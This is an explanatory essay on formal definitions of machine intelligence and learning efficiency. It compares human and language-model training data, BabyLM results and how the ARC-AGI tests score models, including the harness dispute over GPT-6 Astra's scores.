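Strong priors lower the score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by reducing the difficulty in the numerator. Existing skills are therefore almost no evidence of intelligence under this formula. The trained version of Drill, the invented system with 1,000 skills, would score close to zero on those 1,000 tasks because it already contains the solutions. Novice would score much higher on tasks it had never seen.

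### What each formula rewards

| | Breadth | Learning speed | Existing knowledge | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Rewarded, mostly in simple environments | Rewarded when delay loses reward | Free | Free |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Rewarded according to the chosen weights | No separate charge for experience | No separate charge | Charged in the "efficient" version |
| Chollet, 2019 | Rewarded across the chosen scope | Rewarded directly | Charged | Free |

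Chollet's formula rewards both breadth and learning speed, but it lets one make up for the other. If all tasks have equal value, a narrow system that scores 2.0 on 30 tasks and 0 on another 70 averages 0.6, the same as a system that scores 0.6 on all 100. Fourati found the same problem with averaging a checklist of abilities. Because the average hides this difference in breadth, a single score from Chollet's formula can't show that a system can learn *any* skill a person can.

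Chollet's definition also leaves out computing. A program that tested a trillion possible rules against three examples would still count as having only three examples' worth of experience. Chollet acknowledged that researchers might want to measure computing, time, energy or risk as well, but in 2019 he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing to measure. Someone who wants to exclude brute-force search would need to add a term like Goertzel's.

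Thomas (2025) separates generality from efficiency in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*. He defines AGI as an artificial system that can create and improve explanations without limit, and intelligence as how efficiently a system does so. Two such systems could in principle arrive at the same knowledge even if one took far longer, much as any general-purpose computer can run another's programs. By these definitions, someone can be a slow learner without lacking general intelligence. A machine that needed 10,000 years to learn what a person learns in a week would also count as AGI, which is why the learning definition includes a human-like limit on experience.

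### Measures that nobody can calculate

Legg and Hutter's score can't be calculated exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible environment. Chollet's score has the same problem, since his definitions of priors, experience and difficulty all depend on shortest programs.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. They run many statistical tests instead. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

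In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the 2007 definition into a practical test. The original paper had suggested generating random programs as environments, testing an agent in each and weighting the results by program length. An older test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, uses a complexity measure that is computable because it counts running time as well as program length. The person or program taking the test predicts the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only observes patterns and never has to act.

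Chollet's practical solution is to compare systems without calculating the formula. If two systems can learn the same set of tasks, start with similar priors and reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is the one that needs less experience on average. Chollet's ARC puzzles are an attempt to create these conditions. This is much less ambitious than a universal scale, but it is enough for the learning definition.

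### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In these theories, an idealised computer called the *reference machine* fixes the language. Changing the machine alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits. Each bit doubles or halves that environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

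The choice of reference machine can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another reference machine needs 10 bits for the first of the three invented environments and only 2 for the third. The narrow agent's score then falls from 0.25 to about 0.001 and the broad agent's rises from 0.157 to about 0.282, even though neither agent has changed.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

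Their method is easiest to see with a silly rule, such as "always press the left button":

1. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule.
2. If the agent ever breaks the rule, the environment gives no reward from then on.
3. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment an enormous weight.

An AIXI built on that machine would keep pressing the left button, because it would consider any experiment far too risky unless it already expected very little reward.

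Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the dependence in 2007, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true of machines people would actually choose, since the 2015 examples are deliberately strange. But it is hard to say what makes a machine simple. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considered requiring that a second machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, or the reverse, but the result then depends on which second machine is chosen.

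*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for a different reason. It supports measuring decision-making across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. Success in simple environments isn't more important just because betting on a simple pattern may be sensible when someone has to guess. Goertzel's approach is easier to defend here because evaluators have to choose the weights openly and critics can argue about them.

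### No learner is best at everything

By the *no-free-lunch theorem*, any two methods for solving problems do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Suppose a learner has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, half of them begin with 0 and half with 1, so predicting 0 to continue the pattern is no more likely to be right than predicting 1. A learner can beat chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it will meet.

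Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They add that a system with finite energy can devote almost none to each of infinitely many tasks. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, which isn't always true. Learning to read, for example, helps with law, cooking and chemistry.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight. They are right, and these weights are the kind of assumption that the theorem implies a learner needs. An agent that is best on average under those weights may not be best under others.

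Chollet accepts the limit and chooses human tasks as his scope. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but fitness would not help on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding short routes between points on a map but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the *longest* route. They can also solve shape-fitting puzzles in two dimensions, but find them harder in three and effectively can't solve them in four.

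Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but that is again an objection to the word "general". The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others across every conceivable problem, but it doesn't rule out one that can learn whatever people can learn.

### Counting what a system already knows

The hardest term to measure is P, prior knowledge. Chollet admitted that fully quantifying it would generally be impractical, so he recommended comparing systems with similar priors. To describe human priors, he relied on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that proposes humans start life with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and space and shape. He thought a fair test should depend on these and avoid things people have to learn, such as words or the meaning of an arrow.

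This works reasonably well for a puzzle made of coloured shapes. It is harder to apply to bookkeeping, because an adult who starts a bookkeeping course already knows how to read, add and use a calendar. Those abilities are priors for the new task even though she learned them, and nobody can say what fraction of the solution they contain. She also has priors from evolution. Chollet argued that a newborn's innate knowledge can't be vast, because genes can pass on only limited information about the world, but he didn't establish how much there is.

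For an LLM, pretraining text raises the same problem on a much larger scale. It makes little difference whether an evaluator calls that text priors or experience, because the formula adds the two together. The result depends on how much of a task's solution the model has already absorbed.

Suppose a model learns a bookkeeping task from a few examples, which count as 0.05 of new experience. Generalisation difficulty can't exceed the part of the solution that was missing at the start, so it is at most 1 − P, where P is the part pretraining supplied. If pretraining supplied half the solution, the model could score at most 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. If pretraining supplied 95% of it, the model could score at most 0.05 / 1.00, or 0.05. The model would behave identically in both cases, but its highest possible score would be about 18 times higher in the first.

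## How much experience does a language model bring to a new task?

Suppose an accountant shows five correctly coded invoices to a 20-year-old trainee and to an LLM, and both then code the sixth correctly. If only the invoices count as experience, the LLM learned as efficiently as the trainee. But the LLM had already read trillions of words, many of them about bookkeeping, and the trainee had spent 20 years listening, reading and looking at things. Whether the LLM meets the learning definition depends on how much of this earlier experience counts.

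### Words heard and words read

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, according to the estimate used in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That makes 20 to 70 million words by the age of ten. Individual children differ a lot. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports recordings of 84 two-year-olds, whose homes averaged 17,267 adult words a day, or about 6.3 million a year, with a range of about 4,000 to 34,000 a day.

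The psychologist Michael Frank uses a wider range that also allows for reading. In his code for a chart, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, the lower bound is 100,000 words a month, and the upper bound is a million words a month plus 250,000 words of reading a week after age five.

Developers measure an LLM's training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yann LeCun puts the typical amount at 20 trillion tokens, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 20 trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its open model Qwen3 in 2025.

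| | Words so far, on Frank's bounds | How many times more the LLM has read |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old | 12 million to 185 million | 81,000 to 1.25 million |
| 20-year-old | 24 million to 435 million | 34,000 to 625,000 |

Someone who heard 7 million words a year would need more than two million years to hear 15 trillion. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that these models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children.

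### If pretraining counts as experience

If all this reading counts as experience, LLMs are much less efficient learners than people. Joscha Bach, who objects to models that take in the whole internet, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less than people have, and would learn and reason much better. This standard is stricter than the one the learning definition sets.

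Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but in his view teenagers know what they know more deeply and avoid mistakes that models make. He compared a model to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests, and expected a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career.

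The ratios in the table exaggerate the difference, though, because an LLM also ends up knowing far more than a child. Few ten-year-olds can summarise a contract in several languages. A fairer comparison would give a model about as many words as a child hears and test what it learns.

### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have held a yearly contest called BabyLM, in which entrants train a language model on a limited amount of text. The limit is 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. Warstadt and colleagues compare the smaller amount to what a child hears in the first two to five years of life. More than half of the text they supplied for the first contest was transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest included children's books and Wikipedia articles. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues kept the same limits for the 2026 contest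 and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Training on trillions more words therefore seems to make little difference to basic grammar.

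Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead ignores the sentence's structure and produces "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Bazin and colleagues report that small models barely beat chance at forming questions, and that increasing their training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. They estimate that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

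The contest scores also somewhat overstate how well the models learn from limited text, because entrants can train on the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model in the 100-million-word track can process a billion words, over twice Frank's upper bound for a 20-year-old. The organisers of the earlier contests defended repetition by arguing that people revisit experiences in memory. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating the two as equivalent.

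Only a third of the training text for the model with the record BLiMP scores came from the BabyLM collection. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger LLM. The model therefore also benefited indirectly from the far larger amount of text used to train that LLM.

The most recent scores are from a public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Their own model was first with 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. These were not the contest's final results. Each score is an average of nine measures, including how well the model's predictions match human reading times, so it can't be read as the percentage of language that a model has mastered.

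The separate measures are more informative. Yang and colleagues compare ten entries on a test of everyday physical knowledge, and these scored between about 36 and 41, where guessing would score 37.5. So 10 million words of text can teach a model a fair amount of grammar but almost no physical common sense. A three-year-old who has heard about as many words knows what happens to a cup pushed off a table, but she has also learned from handling objects.

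### Pretraining as evolution and schooling

A defender of LLMs can reply that the trainee didn't start from nothing either. Natural selection had shaped her brain over hundreds of millions of years, and she had been to school. If we don't count that background when we measure how quickly she learns to handle the invoices, perhaps we shouldn't count the model's pretraining either. Only examples from the new task would then count, and in-context learning would often look as fast as human learning. An LLM can start finding "equiantonyms", the made-up word from the Noema essay, after a one-sentence definition, and a person would need at least that much.

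The main objection to the comparison with evolution is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes, and that has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. At LeCun's figure of 3 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, 80,000 times the genome's capacity. A trained model is smaller than its training text, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would still be over 1,000 times the size of the genome.

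This is a convincing argument against the idea that people inherit a large store of facts, but a much weaker one against the idea that they inherit a very good way of learning, because a short set of instructions can have large effects. Genes can also supply some skills almost complete, such as a foal's ability to stand within hours of birth.

Evolution is therefore more like the work of the engineers who design a model's network and training method than like pretraining. If so, the counterpart of pretraining is what a person hears and reads while growing up. Even with lessons and textbooks included, that is tens of thousands of times less than the text a model is trained on.

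Sutskever has a different argument against giving evolution too much credit. He accepts that it may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, which suggests that people have a better method of learning. That is plausible, but people designed algebra and programming languages to suit human minds, so abilities that evolved for other purposes could make both easier to learn.

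A better defence of LLMs, which doesn't need the analogy, is that the learning definition concerns what a finished system can learn, so how the system was trained may not matter. An employer who wants to know how quickly a trainee learns doesn't count her earlier education against her. Pretraining would likewise be part of building the learner, and the test would begin after that.

An LLM acquires its ability to learn from a few examples by training on more text than anybody meets in a lifetime. In the BabyLM contests, Charpentier and colleagues tried to test models through instructions and examples in the input, but found that 100 million words of training text were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier research on *induction heads*, small mechanisms inside a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. These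 developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A person who hears 7 million words a year would need about 270 years to reach even the lower figure. Charpentier and colleagues hope that better methods will produce the same mechanisms from much less data.

Pretraining should therefore count as experience when judging a training method, and by that measure people need far less experience than models. It need not count when judging whether a trained model can now learn as people do, provided the task is new to the model. That condition is hard to meet with a task as common as coding invoices. The ARC tests are meant to meet it by using unfamiliar puzzles and, more recently, games in which testers can compare how many actions a model and a person take.

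### If the senses count

Words are only a small part of a child's experience. LeCun estimates that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes,

or nearly twice the 60 terabytes of text in his typical LLM. On this way of counting, a four-year-old has had more data than the model, and the human advantage in efficiency disappears.

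In a February 2026 speech, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun used a similar estimate to argue instead that the internet contains too little text to produce human-level intelligence. He wants AI systems to learn how the physical world works, largely from video.

Megabytes are a poor measure of experience, however. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes of visual data and learns almost nothing, while the same amount of text would fill thousands of books. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by counting only information that is relevant and new to the learner, but nobody knows how to calculate that for four years of visual input.

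Children who are blind from birth are better evidence, because they miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes of visual input and still learn to talk, reason and go to school. So vision can't explain most of the human advantage in learning language. It may well explain why children have more physical common sense than a model trained on 10 million words, though touch and movement can supply much of that too.

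Training small models on images as well as text hasn't closed the gap either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers released a collection of captioned images, but none of the entries that used images beat the organisers' own baseline models. In 2025 there was only one such entry, and it did worse. Captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees, though, because they don't move and a model can't pick up an object in them to learn its weight. Frank lists social interaction as another possible explanation for children's efficiency, alongside the senses and the concepts children start with. A parent, for example, notices what a toddler is looking at and names it, an interaction that captioned images can't provide.

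### Twenty hours of driving practice

LeCun gave the best-known version of the efficiency objection on 22 November 2026. An Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, that he had worked on with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no "level-5" self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). Level 5 means driving without human help in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026).

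Somebody answered that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". LeCun's own estimate of what children see supports this. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and 15 hours a day after that, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 87,000 hours. By then she has learned to judge distances, predict what pedestrians will do, and recognise a wet road, often from the back seat of a car. In 20 hours of driving practice, she mostly learns the controls and the rules.

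The reply reduces the gap but doesn't close it. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times as much as 20 hours, and still more than 11,000 times as much as 87,000 hours. Neither ratio is exact, because developers don't necessarily train on everything they collect and much of motorway driving is repetitive, but repetition alone would be hard pressed to explain a gap of this size.

LeCun's comparison is also unfair in one respect, because a new driver with 20 hours' practice can't drive safely in all conditions either. Another reply to LeCun is that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. This shows that machines can drive, but not that they learned to do so efficiently. LeCun's objection also applies more directly to driving systems than to LLMs, and someone who counts only what a finished LLM can learn from its input could accept it entirely.

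### Learning that lasts

Even a model that learns quickly from examples in its input may not keep what it learns. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. Learning from examples in the input, called in-context learning, doesn't change them, so it can't be continual learning, in which later lessons build on earlier ones.

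The difference matters much more over a year's work than over six invoices. Suppose a firm corrects its LLM bookkeeper 50 times a day, using 200 words each time. After 250 working days, the corrections come to 2.5 million words. The firm can use notes or a search tool to put the relevant ones back into the model's input for each new task. But a person who receives the same corrections gradually stops needing them and gets better at cases the corrections didn't cover.

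The obvious solution is to keep adjusting the parameters as the model works, but training on new material can damage old abilities. In controlled tasks with small models, Yang and colleagues found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items after further training and still be unable to apply the same operation to new ones. A test that used only familiar items would miss this damage.

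Yang and colleagues also made some progress in their experiments, and they credit most of the research to Qiushi Engine, an AI system that they say planned and ran the work autonomously. The system started with a model that already scored 42.02 on the BabyLM leaderboard and hid more of the nearby clues in the training text, so that the model had to use information from further back. It also trained the model to keep making the same predictions as before on ordinary text. Both runs of this method did better than ordinary further training from the same starting point, and one produced the leading score of 42.25.

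That improvement is less than a quarter of a point, in a very small model, and it came from a planned round of training on selected text. In February, LeCun presented persistent memory only as a goal for his new company's systems. A bookkeeping model would have to learn from corrections it happened to receive during the day, without anyone preparing them, and still be able to do the rest of its work the next morning.

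## What do the ARC tests show about learning unfamiliar tasks?

A fair test of how quickly a finished model learns needs tasks that are new both to the model and to the people who trained it. François Chollet has tried to supply such tasks since 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs three versions of his test: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses essentially the learning definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently. During 2026, the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to full marks. This is probably the best evidence yet that a machine can learn something new from as little experience as a person.

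### Finding a rule from a few coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from before-and-after grids and applies it to a new one. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Here is a small invented puzzle of this kind, where B is a blue cell, R is a red one and a dot is empty:

```
      Example 1                Example 2             Test
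before      after        before      after        before
B . . . .   R . . . .    B . . . .   B . . . .    . . . . B
B . . B .   R . . B .    B . . . .   B . . . .    B B . . B
B . . B .   R . . B .    B . . . .   B . . . .    . . . . B
. . . . .   . . . . .    . . . . .   . . . . .    . . . . B
. . . . .   . . . . .    . B B B B   . R R R R    B B B . .
```

In Example 1, the line on the left turns red. That could be because it is on the left, taller than the other line, or longer. In Example 2, the line on the left is also taller but stays blue, so only length explains both examples. In the test grid, the vertical line of four cells should turn red and the two horizontal lines should stay blue.

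The solver has to produce the whole grid and gets two attempts. Each puzzle has a different rule, so working out one doesn't help with the next. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only Core Knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People spend about 30 seconds on average on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

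The human scores for ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles come from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested over 400 members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two had solved. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore doesn't mean that a typical person gets every puzzle right, and a model that scores 95% may well do better than most of the people who took part.

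### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games, and the foundation has published 25 of them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and nobody explains what the controls do or how to win.

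In a game code-named cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice a pattern in the top left corner, and realise that the goal is to reproduce it by turning the container the right way before each dip. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

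The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation chose the games. Its staff watched 486 people make 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a game could qualify even if eight of the ten failed. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

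### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because finishing a level by trying everything would show little intelligence. For each level, the formula is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

The human standard is roughly the median among the people who completed that level, so it excludes those who gave up.

Suppose the human figure for level 4 of a game is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)<sup>2</sup> = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure, 100 actions in this case, where the formula gives 4%. A model that takes fewer actions than the human figure can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 4 makes up 4/15 of the score, so scoring 64%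 on it adds about 17 percentage points to the model's game score, out of a possible 27 or so.

Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human figure would score about 63%. A model that matched people in 63% of the games and scored zero in the rest would get the same total, so the total is not the share of games a model solved.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. In this respect the test follows Chollet's 2019 theory, which rates a system lower for using more experience but not for using more computing.

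### From near zero to full marks

Chollet's first ARC puzzles stayed hard for AI systems for a long time. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private set with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Making LLMs larger barely improved their scores when they answered without reasoning first. The large gains came with models that work through a problem in steps before they answer, such as o3.

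Models improved much faster on the later versions. In March 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude 3.7 scored zero, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. By the end of the year, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%, or 54% with extra software that made it check and revise its answers.

No model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, when the human standard was the second-best of ten players. The ARC Prize Foundation then adopted the easier median standard, and its April paper put the best launch score at 0.50%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

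| | Early score | Later score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with extra software, late 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 100% |

The last column comes from the table in ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November. The earlier scores don't all come from the same set of puzzles, so only the large differences matter.

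The same table suggests that solving the puzzles and playing the games are separate abilities. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet scores 72.44%. Part of that difference may come from how ARC Prize ran each model, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Unlike the puzzles, which present the evidence at the start, the games require the player to gather it while playing.

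ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by these two weaker models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model failed because it identified what a key did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth step that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it still scored zero. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they completed a level by luck. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, and that assumption ruined its attempt at the next level.

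### Astra's two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model in a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between one move and the next, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer supplies. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that the public can't see, at several levels of reasoning effort:

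| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected performance with the adapter but affected it a lot on the Standard harness. Strangely, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, and the Standard harness lets it keep that reply.

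The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The foundation had paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so Astra was roughly 27 times as expensive. Neither harness lowers the model's score for the higher cost.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still an eightfold increase within two months.

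The November table doesn't name its harnesses, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 can only be the adapter result. The table therefore appears to show each model's best setup, so GPT-6.2's 100% needs the same caution. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, reports that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

### Which harness is fairer

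ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special software. Researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games and then built such software, called a harness, for Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness.

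The adapter is different because its features are general. OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these settings, compared with 7.8% officially. That is nearly five times as much, but OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark was not allowed, but that settings were fair if they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

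That seems right when the comparison is with people. The players in San Francisco had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who, after each key press, forgot every thought she hadn't written down would also do badly. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all face the same restriction. The foundation also expects a future AGI to be able to win under those conditions, which Astra could not do reliably in September.

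### Fewer actions than people

Astra scored 98.6% in a run with the adapter and maximum effort. In that run, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The leading models showed an almost all-or-nothing pattern. Once a model had grasped how a game worked, it usually finished in about as many actions as people needed. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI that solved a game might have to explore far more than a person, as programs that search by brute force still do.

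Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It described each game in a compact notation of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and rules. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed in order the changes to make to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. Astra had moved from identifying single effects to building a working model of the game, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had rarely managed.

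Luck can't explain the result, because the foundation aimed for levels that random key presses would win at most once in 10,000 tries, although tutorial levels can be easier. Astra also couldn't have memorised the solutions unless the private games had leaked.

However, an action count includes both learning how a level works and finishing it. Suppose a person spends 15 actions learning the rules and another 25 finishing the level, when the shortest route takes 12. A machine that also needed 15 actions to learn the rules but then took the shortest route would use 27 actions instead of 40, about a third fewer, without having learned any faster. Astra can plan for any length of time without adding to its action count, so some of its advantage probably comes from finishing levels by shorter routes. The result is good evidence that Astra needed no more experience than people did, but weaker evidence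 that it needed only half as much.

### How unfamiliar the games were

A private game can be new to a model that has already trained on thousands of similar ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues reported that something like this had happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and their prompt did not explain which colour each number stood for. But in its reasoning about one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the standard ARC colour code. The model's training must have included a lot of ARC material.

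Ordinary overfitting means memorising the training examples. Chollet and colleagues had in mind a broader kind that depends on knowledge of the whole domain. A reasoning model that has seen enough puzzles of one type can adapt to new ones nearby, so a private test that closely resembles the public examples no longer measures how it copes with the unfamiliar. A developer could even do this deliberately, in a loop:

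1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and start again.

Little in the private set would be really new to a system trained on millions of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had trained their systems this way on purpose or by accident, or how much it had raised the scores.

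ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make training for the test harder. The private games use mechanics that hardly overlap with those of the 25 public ones. The designers also compared games in pairs, and suspected that two were too alike if a single program could play both and was at most half the combined length of a separate program for each. But a company can still hire people to make hundreds of games with coloured grids and no instructions, then train a model on them. ARC Prize cannot inspect what went into a closed model's training, although it can ban a harness written for its benchmark.

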